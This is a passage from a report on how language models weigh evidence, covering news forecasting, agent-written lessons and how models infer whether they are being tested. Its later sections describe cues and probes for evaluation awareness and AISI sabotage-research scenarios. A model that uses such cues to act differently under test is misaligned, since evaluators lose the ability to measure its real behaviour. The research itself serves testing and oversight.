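In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that source labels made no difference in a forecasting system built on a small model. The same articles moved the forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether they were attributed to major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common outlets in the collection. This seems to conflict with the preferences that Schuster and colleagues found, but in that study the labels appeared right next to the competing answers. Lu and Zhang's model worked from summaries of the articles, which may have omitted the publisher. A tester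 should check that the label is still in the text when the model makes its final estimate.

### Episodes that someone selected

To test whether a model allows for selection, a tester can describe the same episodes in every prompt and change only how they were selected. Suppose a tool with a constant success rate has succeeded in 18 of 20 independent runs. With a uniform prior, its estimated success rate is 86.4%. Each version of the prompt then describes the same four failures.

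| How the four failures reached the prompt | Correct estimate |
|---|---|
| The team ran the tool 10 more times and reported every result. The other 6 runs succeeded. | 78.1% |
| The team ran the tool 40 more times. An alert system forwarded every failure and nothing else. | 88.7% |
| An engineer searched thousands of other runs for four failures to use in a training course. | 86.4% |

In the second version, four reports of failure should raise the estimate, because the other 36 runs must have succeeded. In the third, the engineer went looking for failures, so the estimate shouldn't move. A model that lowers its estimate by about the same amount in all three versions isn't accounting for how the failures were selected.

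The studies of copies don't vary selection in this way. In a related study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report that individually true pieces of information led most of 14 models to accept claims that the information didn't establish. Checking that every report is accurate therefore doesn't show that a model's conclusion follows from the reports.

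### Forecasting from news

Forecasting combines all these problems. Some news articles copy others, sources vary in quality, and the news rarely covers events that nobody expects to happen. If no one has proposed a merger between two companies, no article will report that they didn't merge. A forecaster who reads only the articles will find many more reasons to expect events than to doubt them.

Lu and Zhang's ordinary runs show how this can affect small models. They used 500 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, about events of which 15% happened. For each question, the system searched for earlier news articles, kept the relevant ones, summarised them and made a forecast. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

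| Model | Average forecast without news | Average forecast with news | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 49% | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 42% | 48% | 0.192 | 0.226 |

Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, better than either model. News made the models slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but it worsened their scores because it raised forecasts that were already too high.

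The average forecast also rose with the number of articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Events with more coverage may really be more likely, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models gave the articles too much weight. In a more informative control, the researchers gave every question five extra model-written articles that covered the topic without favouring either side. The average forecast rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Because every question got these articles, they weren't evidence that any particular event was more likely, though a model might reasonably take extra coverage as a hint that something is happening.

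The number of articles in one prompt seems to be part of the problem. When Qwen made a separate forecast from each article and the system took the median, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

Larger models don't show such a consistent effect. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions, with and without up to ten news excerpts. With news, accuracy rose from 63% to 66% for GPT-5, but fell from 66% to 63% for GPT-4.1, from 63% to 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 63% to 59% for DeepSeek-R1. Each change amounts to six questions or fewer, so these could easily be due to chance. Accuracy changed more within some subjects, each of which had 25 questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%.

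Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations and describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one:

- **Recency bias:** A model expected the S&P 500 share index to stay below 6,050 on a certain date. It changed its mind after reading headlines about record highs.
- **Rumours:** A model doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It switched to yes after reading that such a rise was "likely".
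- **Changed meanings:** A question asked when applications would open for MATS, a recurring academic programme. The search returned news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about that.

The third is a misreading, not a case of overweighting an event. The first two might be overweighting, but a wrong forecast doesn't prove it. The index forecast rose from 34% to 54%, and good news may have justified part of that rise even though the index didn't reach 6,050.

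*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that models respond far too weakly to news. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each combining a news item with a yes-or-no question from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. The model made one forecast as of the day the question appeared and another, with the news item in the prompt, as of the day of that item. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in Metaculus's combined forecast.

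The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed unchanged when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. The size of the change typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 percentage points. When asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. The two larger models they tested this way chose "leave it alone" too often.

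That last result is the clearest sign of underreaction, and the others are harder to interpret. A typical difference of 15 points could come from changes that were too small, too large or in the wrong direction. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. If the crowd moved from 60% to 62%, a model that sensibly stayed at 6 was marked wrong. The crowd could also use everything published between the two dates, while the model saw a single item picked by an automatic search. The crowd's change is therefore not the correct response to that item.

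Even so, both findings could be right, because they concern different errors. Lu and Zhang found that forecasts were too high on average, while Yuan and colleagues measured how forecasts changed after a particular item. Suppose the base rate is 15%, favourable articles should raise the forecast to 25%, and unfavourable ones should lower it to 5%. If a model answers 50% after favourable articles and 40% after unfavourable ones, its forecasts are 30 points too high on average, but the gap between them is only half as large as it should be. The model gives too much weight to the existence of coverage and too little to its content.

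The amount of news also matters. EvolveCast's main test used one item, while Lu and Zhang's system could keep up to ten articles. When Yuan and colleagues added all the earlier news items, the number of times one of the larger models wrongly predicted a rise when the crowd's forecast hadn't moved went from 221 to 278. This fits the upward drift that Lu and Zhang observed.

None of these forecasting tests used a model from the second half of 2026. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that a current model in reasoning mode could do much better, but their prompts supplied the correlations that a news reader has to guess.

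A tester could use the equation from the forecasting game to measure both errors in a current model. The equation relates the outcome minus the latest forecast to the revision. The questions should concern events after the model's training, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the outcome minus the forecast is negative on average, the forecasts are too high. A positive slope, *b*, means the revisions are too small. In the invented example, the average is −30 points and *b* is +1, so the test would detect both errors. The tester should average several forecasts for each question, since random variation lowers *b*. The tester could then check for double counting by adding a labelled reprint of an article the model has already read, which should barely change the forecast.

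## Judging the lessons an agent writes from its own runs

A stored lesson is advice that an agent writes after a run and reads before later ones. If an agent overreacts to a database timeout and saves the lesson "avoid the database, it is unreliable", the mistake can affect later runs.

### How a run becomes a lesson

*Reflexion* (2023) is an early version of the method. After each attempt at a task, the agent receives a success-or-failure signal or a score. A model turns this feedback into a short text, which the agent reads before the next attempt. The method raised success on simulated household tasks by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds, without changing the model's parameters.

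*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from repeated attempts at one task to a stream of different tasks. When a run ends, a language model judges whether it succeeded. The model then gets one of two prompts, depending on that judgment, and writes a few lessons about why the run worked or what went wrong. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

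On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the agent's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. That makes sense if most failures on a website have a recurring cause, such as a misleading menu.

The judge labeled only 72.7% of the shopping runs correctly, but when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. This suggests that wrong labels at these rates do little harm, but it doesn't address bad luck. If an agent makes a sound decision and the run fails by chance, "failure" is the correct label, so even with a perfect judge, the run would go to the prompt for explaining what went wrong.

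### A chance failure of the better tool

In October 2026, Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck*, the study of two tools described earlier, tested what happens next. It used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. A log showed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, so one more result couldn't change which was better.

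For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned it either a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson about that run, using ReasoningBank's prompts with small changes. Then a new session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and chose which tool to call first. The note was one of these:

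- the lesson about that run
- a lesson about the same choice of tool with the opposite result
- an irrelevant fact
- a bare instruction to use the worse tool

Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. After the better tool failed by chance, they chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases when the note was a lesson about that failure, compared with 0.4% with either an irrelevant note or a lesson about a success. Every session showed the model the same log and the failure, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools.

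A lesson about the better tool's failure had almost no effect on its own. When that tool had just succeeded, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

Nakayashiki's main measure, the interaction, is how much more the previous result affected the choice with the lesson than with an irrelevant note. It was 11.2 percentage points overall. It was 18.1 points when the log didn't state that failures were independent and 4.2 points when it did, in which case letting the previous result affect the choice is a clear error.

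A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect, with an interaction of 0.002. One possible reason is that the prompt for failed runs is worded as if something went wrong and tells the model to explain how to prevent it. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave reliability as its reason for choosing the better tool but gave no reason for choosing the worse one, so the model had a stated reason to criticise when it wrote a lesson about the failure. Grok 4.7 criticised that reason in one lesson, titled "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages alone".

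### What the lessons said, and two changes to the prompt

One lesson written by Qwen 3.8 Max shows how reasonable advice can lead to a bad choice. One backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196, and according to the log, failures were independent. After the better tool failed, Qwen advised trying the other tool immediately, in the same run. The new session applied this advice to the first call of the next run and chose the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5, writing about a similar failure, called it "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the better tool.

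So a model can go wrong in reading a lesson as well as in writing one, and the study doesn't show how often each happens. It also can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice, because none of the notes restated the failure without giving advice. The experiments with copied reports suggest repetition alone could matter.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the prompt. One added guidance to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used the same prompt after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

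| Model | Lesson, original prompts | Lesson, added guidance | Lesson, single prompt | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
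| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all 11** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** | **0.4%** |

The statistical analysis confirmed the effect in the first six models and bounded it below 0.10 in the other five. Two of the six, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, almost never obeyed the bare instruction to use the worse tool, so checking whether an agent resists planted instructions would have missed the problem in them.

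Both changes helped on average, but neither did much for Mistral. Every failure in the study was temporary, so a writer that never recommended any change would have got a perfect score. We don't know whether agents with these prompts would still learn from a tool that was actually broken.

### Lessons that are too broad

A lesson can do harm even when luck played no part in the run that produced it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added lessons to an agent's memory and measured how its scores changed. Many lessons helped on tasks like the original but lowered scores on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did the most harm, and adding a condition often reduced the harm while keeping the benefit.

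Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution tests each new lesson as a hypothesis before saving it. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check that it did. For example, a lesson might apply when someone asks for a round-trip flight and gives both dates. The agent should then fill in both dates before searching, and a program can check the booking database afterwards.

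The system adds the lesson temporarily and runs three groups of tests, by default with these limits:

- On 8 tasks that the lesson should help with, the average score must rise by at least 3 percentage points.
- On 16 tasks chosen to expose its errors, such as ones just outside its stated conditions, it may fail at most 5% of the time.
- On 16 tasks that the agent could already do, it may cost at most 1 point on average.

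If a lesson helps but also does harm, the system may narrow its conditions once and test it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

When Tang and colleagues left out the tasks designed to expose errors, harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 10.6% of those saved. In one run, the system rejected 101 of 380 proposed lessons even though they had helped enough on the first group of tasks. A system that tested only whether a lesson helped would have saved all 101.

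This is good evidence for testing lessons at the edge of their scope, but luck can also distort the results of such small tests. If one tool succeeds 85% of the time and another 75%, the worse tool will get more successes in eight runs of each about 20% of the time. A lesson that does harm in 10% of borderline cases has a 19% chance of doing none in 16 of them. The method also needs a reliable way to check results. When a language model's judgement replaced the tests' automatic checks, success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 36.7%.

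### Keeping the run behind the lesson

Another approach lets the agent look up the run a lesson came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. A language model traced 52% of the failures to a saved item the agent had followed. In 20% of all failures, the item itself was wrong. In others, the agent applied sound advice where it didn't fit, misused it, or overlooked a better item.

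WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of its run and to the full record. It prompts the agent to consult these sources when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links added. With the links, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% with the lessons alone.

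However, the agent failed 9.7% of those same tasks when it was rerun without any memory. A single new failure after adding a lesson is therefore weak evidence that the lesson caused it, so testers need repeated runs here too.

A link to the source run should help most when the writer of a lesson misunderstood what happened. For instance, under one saved rule, a household task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp, but the source run showed that this was wrong. A link is less useful when the run failed because of bad luck, since the failure was real and only other runs can show how unusual it was.

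Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, propose keeping the records of runs but not the lessons. For each new task, their agent either reads relevant past runs directly or writes fresh advice from them, which it discards afterwards. This addresses what they call error reproduction, in which a wrong lesson influences a run and the agent then draws the same wrong lesson from that run. Deleting the original lesson doesn't undo this, because the runs it influenced are still in memory.

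The experiments covered three open models and three sets of tasks over ten rounds of learning. Success averaged 59.9% with temporary advice, 53.5% with stored runs alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both runs and lessons. A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept the advice it had written. Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks was 54.7% when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it. Qwen3-Coder-Next had a smaller drop, from 96.0% to 92.7%.

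The evidence that errors carry over from one lesson to the next is much weaker. Lessons drawn from runs that had used a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves, but Wang and colleagues note that this could have other causes, such as harder tasks.

Their results also seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, where stored lessons clearly helped. Lee and colleagues built the memory once, from runs made without it, so a bad lesson couldn't influence later lessons as it could in the ten-round study. This is only a partial explanation, because the models and the prompts for writing lessons also differed.

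### Copying past runs and decisions

Agents copy past runs as well as lessons, so storing runs instead doesn't remove the problem. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. If the agent saves that output, it can pass the mistakes on to later tasks.

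The experiments mainly used GPT-4o mini. An agent that answered questions about medical records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 examples and 13.0% when it also saved every new run. Saving only runs with correct answers raised accuracy to 38.9%. Accuracy reached 42.7% when the system also deleted stored runs that had repeatedly led to poor results.

This approach relies partly on filtering by correctness, which works well when outcomes reflect the quality of decisions. A wrong answer about a medical record, for example, usually means that the agent made a mistake. With an unreliable tool, the same filter would keep bad choices that happened to succeed and discard good ones that happened to fail. An agent also can't estimate a tool's failure rate from a memory that contains only successes.

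Past decisions can pull a model away from an organisation's written rules. In the study of refund requests and similar cases described earlier, Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide. With this warning, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 39 without it. An explicit instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29 points.

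Wrong records also affected decisions when a keyword search chose the cases. Reversing the stored decisions moved DeepSeek's decisions towards the reversed ones by 25 points, and by 16 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. Some influence is reasonable, since these were borderline requests and earlier decisions can show how a company interprets a vague rule. But the remaining 29 points were a failure to follow the instruction not to rely on past decisions, even if those decisions were useful evidence.

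### Auditing one stored lesson

Suppose an agent in the backup-tool example has saved the rule "If the main backup tool fails, use the other one", and starts its next run with the other tool. An auditor could check the rule as follows.

1. **Find the evidence.** Identify every run behind the lesson and check that its recorded outcome is right. Five notes about the same failure still count as one failure. Find out whether the system saves all runs or only some of them. Here, the evidence is one failure, and the log shows 309 successes in 365 earlier runs.

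2. **State the scope.** Write down when the lesson applies and what it changes. "Try the other tool in the same run" and "start the next run with the other tool" are different claims. The failure may support the first if the run allows another call, but the second needs evidence that the main tool is still likely to fail.

3. **Calculate how surprising the outcome was.** With a uniform prior, the log implies a 15.5% chance of failure on any run, so a failure is unremarkable. If the main tool had become as unreliable as the other one, the chance would be about 46%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3. If the chance of such a decline was 1% before the failure, it is now about 3%, which is far too low to justify switching. A message that the provider has permanently shut the tool down would be different. It would be almost impossible if the tool were working normally, so a single run could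 justify a lasting rule.

4. **Choose a test that could refute the lesson.** A log of individual runs would show what happened after each of the 56 earlier failures. If failures are independent, about 47 of the next runs should have succeeded. If a failure meant that the main tool would do no better than the other one, only about 30 should have. The auditor could decide in advance to reject the rule about the next run if at least 39 succeeded.

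5. **Test how the agent reads it.** Give the agent the lesson in some runs and an irrelevant note in others. Include cases where the tool fails partway through a run, where it failed in the previous run, and where it has clearly stopped working. The lesson should change the agent's choice only where the evidence supports it, and the agent should still abandon a broken tool.

6. **Keep, narrow or delete the lesson.** A narrower version might read: "If the main backup tool fails and the run allows another call, try the other tool. Start the next run with the main tool unless there is evidence of a continuing fault." Save it with a link to its source run and the results of the tests. If the auditor deletes the lesson instead, they should also check any later lessons that came from runs in which the agent had read it.

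## Judging what an agent concludes about its own situation

An agent also has to infer facts about its own situation that its context may not state, such as whether the conversation is a test, what year it is or whether its tools are working. These facts apply beyond the few lines that hint at them, so the agent can give too much weight to a single odd file name or error message, just as it can give too much weight to one unlucky run when writing a lesson from it.

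### How probable is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to judge that it is in a test rather than in real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's interactions is a test, and a cue, such as an obviously invented company name, is 50 times as common in tests as in real use. When the cue appears, the odds of a test rise from 1:999 to 50:999, which is a probability of 4.8%.

The answer is so low because real conversations far outnumber tests. A million interactions include 1,000 tests. If the cue appears in half of the tests and in 1% of real conversations, it appears in 500 tests and 9,990 real conversations. A model that concludes "this is a test" whenever it sees the cue will be wrong about 95% of the time, even though the cue is strong evidence.

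If half of all interactions were tests, the same cue would raise the odds from 1:1 to 50:1, or 98%.

| Share of interactions that are tests | Chance of a test after seeing the cue |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

The cue is equally strong in every row, so a model that is 98% sure it is being tested may have greatly overweighted the cue, or may have weighed it correctly and started from a base rate of 50%.

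People can reasonably disagree about the right base rate because it depends on which interactions they count. Before a company releases a model, nearly all of the model's input comes from training or tests. After release, real users may vastly outnumber testers. The model's parameters can be the same in both periods, so it can't infer which period it is in unless the context gives some clue to the date.

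The base rate also depends on the kind of task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They point out that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that such tests simulate, so a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

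A model can use a narrower base rate as long as it doesn't count the same cue twice. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tasks is a test, and high stakes are 200 times as common in tests as in real use. A high-stakes task then has a 17% chance of being a test. The model can use 17% as its new base rate, but that figure already accounts for the high stakes. If the model counts them again, it will arrive at 98%. Similarly, a multiple-choice layout, formal wording and invented names often occur together in benchmark questions, so all three may provide little more evidence than one.

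### Hits and false alarms

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues studied how well models can tell tests from real use by asking nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts.

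EvalDetectBench updates this work with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions that worked best for each model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

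The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. None of the 12 models is more recent than March 2026, so current models may do better.

But AUROC only measures ranking. A model that gave every real conversation a 60% chance of being a test, and every test 90%, would get a perfect 1.0 despite rating every real conversation as more likely than not to be a test. We also need the false alarm rate, which was high in EvalDetectBench. When six models classified real coding sessions, about half of their answers were "test".

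For comparison, three of the strongest models gave "test" answers more than 83% of the time on a set of actual tests. These two figures come from different questions and different groups of models, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. Taken at face value, a "test" answer is about 1.7 times as probable in a test as in real use. If 1 in 1,000 interactions is a test, a "test" answer raises the chance that the interaction is a test to only about 0.2%.

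The false alarms may not be errors of inference, though. People rarely ask a model whether an ordinary coding session was an evaluation, so being asked is evidence that some of the transcripts are tests. It is fairly sensible for a model to assume a base rate of one half as a result, and in the full benchmark 55% of the transcripts were tests. A tester who wants to count false alarms as errors should state the proportion in the prompt.

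Some of the variation is harder to defend. Li and colleagues cut real coding conversations down to the user's first message and the reply. The judging models answered "test" 57% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the reply, and 68% to 72% of the time when one of five GPT and Gemini models had. When the judging model wrote its own reply to the same messages, it answered "test" 39% to 49% of the time. All the conversations were real, so the style of the replies only misled the judging models.

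The wording of the question made an even larger difference. On two sets of test tasks, one in software and one in office work, GPT-5.4's answer was "test" at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motive for the interaction. When the question was where the same transcripts came from, the answer was "test" more than 89% of the time. The two answers needn't contradict each other, because a realistic office task can look practical and still come from a benchmark. But a tester who used only one of the questions would be badly misled.

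In one of the office tasks, models disagreed about how much weight to give a single cue. The prompt was a request for a spreadsheet of profits and losses, with a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive. GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work also gets reviewed, and concluded that the request was practical. To judge which models weighed the cue correctly, we would need to know how often real users mention grading.

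### Comparing the same tasks in tests and in real use

Tests and real conversations usually differ in subject as well as setting. Souly and colleagues removed much of the difference in subject. They summarised the task in each log of their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Another model then simulated the user and the tools for the same tasks, which produced a matching set of artificial sessions.

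Three Claude models read pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and picked the one more likely to be a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When asked about one session at a time, the models labeled real and simulated sessions as tests at similar rates. The same models easily distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. So these models seem to have relied mainly on what the task was, and hardly at all on flaws in the simulation.

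### Why suspicion during a test isn't evidence of overweighting

In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning mode and 36.3% with it. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures count any mention, including passing ones, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. Even if a model had firmly concluded that every scenario was a test, it would have been right, so this wouldn't show that it had given any cue too much weight.

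The share of tests that a model identifies isn't enough to show overweighting, since a model that called every conversation a test would identify 100% of tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. To find overweighting, we also need to know how often the same model labels real conversations on similar tasks as tests.

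A tester could mix 100 tests with 900 real conversations, tell the model the proportion, and ask how likely each conversation is to be a test. Of the conversations the model rates at about 80%, roughly 80% should be tests. If only 30% are, the model's estimates are too high, probably because it gives too much weight to cues that suggest a test or ignores the stated proportion. The tester can distinguish these explanations by stating a different proportion, such as one half, without changing the conversations. If the estimates stay the same, the model is ignoring the stated proportion.

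A simpler version has an exact answer. The prompt states that 1 in 1,000 conversations on a system is a test, that a certain label appears in 50% of tests and 1% of other conversations, and that this conversation has the label. The probability that this conversation is a test is then 4.8%. Current models will probably get this right, since they are nearly perfect on medical problems of the same form. A correct answer would show that they can do the calculation, but not that they do anything like it when they notice a suspicious file name halfway through a task.

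### When the prompt says that the model is deployed

A context can also include a direct statement about the model's situation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell models that they were deployed, then asked whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. The models still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the text that followed the system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the rate was similar or higher.

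Baek and colleagues expected a rate near zero if the models had accepted the statement. But the models were in an experiment, so the statement was false and the answers that rejected it were correct. The statement may also have been weak evidence. A company that deploys a model has little reason to tell it that its users are real, while a tester who wants a realistic simulation has good reason to. If such statements are as common in tests as in real use, they shouldn't change the estimate.

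Writing style also affected the answers. GPT-5 wrote 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, and one in the style of an ordinary user. The researchers randomly matched these paragraphs with programming questions. The AI researcher style raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points.

Some increase is reasonable because AI researchers write many of the tests that models see, but researchers also use models for ordinary work, so the increase shouldn't be very large. If we treat the share of answers as a probability, a rise from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Researcher-style text could well be more than 2.3 times as common in tests as in real use, but nobody seems to have measured this, so the result isn't evidence of overweighting.

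Baek and colleagues also compared three pairs of models, each with one version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The reasoning versions answered "evaluation" 9 to 31 points more often. They cited details such as an unusually well-structured specification, which the other versions explained away. Reasoning brought estimates closer to the correct answer in the coin-toss tests, and it produced more correct answers here too. However, none of the prompts came from a real user, so reasoning might have increased false alarms just as much.

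### From format to content

The kind of cue models cite seems to change with their size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models, with 1 to about 14 billion parameters, to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. Another model then sorted the explanations by type.

In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the layout of the prompt or artificial-looking details. In the largest models this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons were that the model recognised a known benchmark or could infer the purpose of the prompt. An analysis of two Phi-3 models found a similar pattern. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the evidence for a test in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one, which suggests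 that the larger model used more of the text.

These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers. Also, the comparison in one of the two datasets was between school maths problems and real chats, and layout alone would be enough to tell those apart.

The same problem affects probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and found that a probe that seems to detect evaluation awareness may be responding to the format of benchmark questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Devbunova, who trained probes on examples that varied format and context separately and found that they did pick up a real signal of context. A behavioural test can use the same control by rewriting benchmark questions as casual requests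 and real requests as benchmark questions.

A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to what a probe finds. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a probe at the best layer separated tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of suspicion, and the correlation between the probe's score and stated suspicion stayed below 0.19. The probe may partly reflect format, but this is still a good reason to ask the model for a probability instead of searching its answers for remarks about tests.

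### Working out the current year

A model learns nothing from its training about events after the data ends, but people may use it for years afterwards. Suppose the data ends in December 2023, the company releases the model in September 2024, and people use it equally often in each of the next 24 months. If the context contains no clue to the date, there is a 17% chance that the year is 2024, a 50% chance that it is 2025 and a 33% chance that it is 2026. It cannot be 2023, so a model that answers "2023" has ignored the base rate of its own use.

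van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models do tend to answer this way. They read out the year by two methods. One was to ask for it directly. The other was to give the model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and see whether it continued with a past-tense verb. They took the current year to be the first for which present or future verbs were more probable than past ones.

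In 13 models without instruction tuning, the year implied by verb tense differed from the end of the training data by an average of only 0.85 years. Direct questions about the year produced scattered answers before instruction tuning. Afterward, the two Olmo 2 models that the researchers followed through training consistently answered 2023, the year their training data ended.

The researchers then put a sentence stating the current year into the system prompt, using every year from 1900 to 2250. A 1-billion-parameter model they had trained on prompts containing such a sentence gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tense matched in only 1.7%. The gap also appeared in some larger models. Qwen3.5-9B gave the stated year every time, but its verb tense matched in about 1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B also gave the stated year every time, and its verb tense matched in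 53% of cases.

A tester who asked only for the year would therefore conclude that one sentence had completely changed the model's estimate, while a tester who looked only at verb tense would conclude that it had almost no effect. Neither result shows that the model weighted the sentence wrongly. A user might stipulate "The current year is 1900" for a story, so the model can be right to answer 1900, and no sensible reader would take the sentence as evidence of the real date.

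A dated document would make a better test. Suppose the model with data up to December 2023 reads a news article from March 2025. The article rules out earlier dates but is weak evidence of how much time has passed since. The remaining dates run from March 2025 to August 2026. If an old article is as likely to turn up as a new one, there is a 56% chance that the year is 2025 and a 44% chance that it is 2026. A model that confidently answers "March 2025" has treated the article's date as the date of the conversation. A timestamp from a tool call a second ago is much stronger evidence, and the model should follow it unless there is reason to think the clock is wrong.

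### Six facts and a persona

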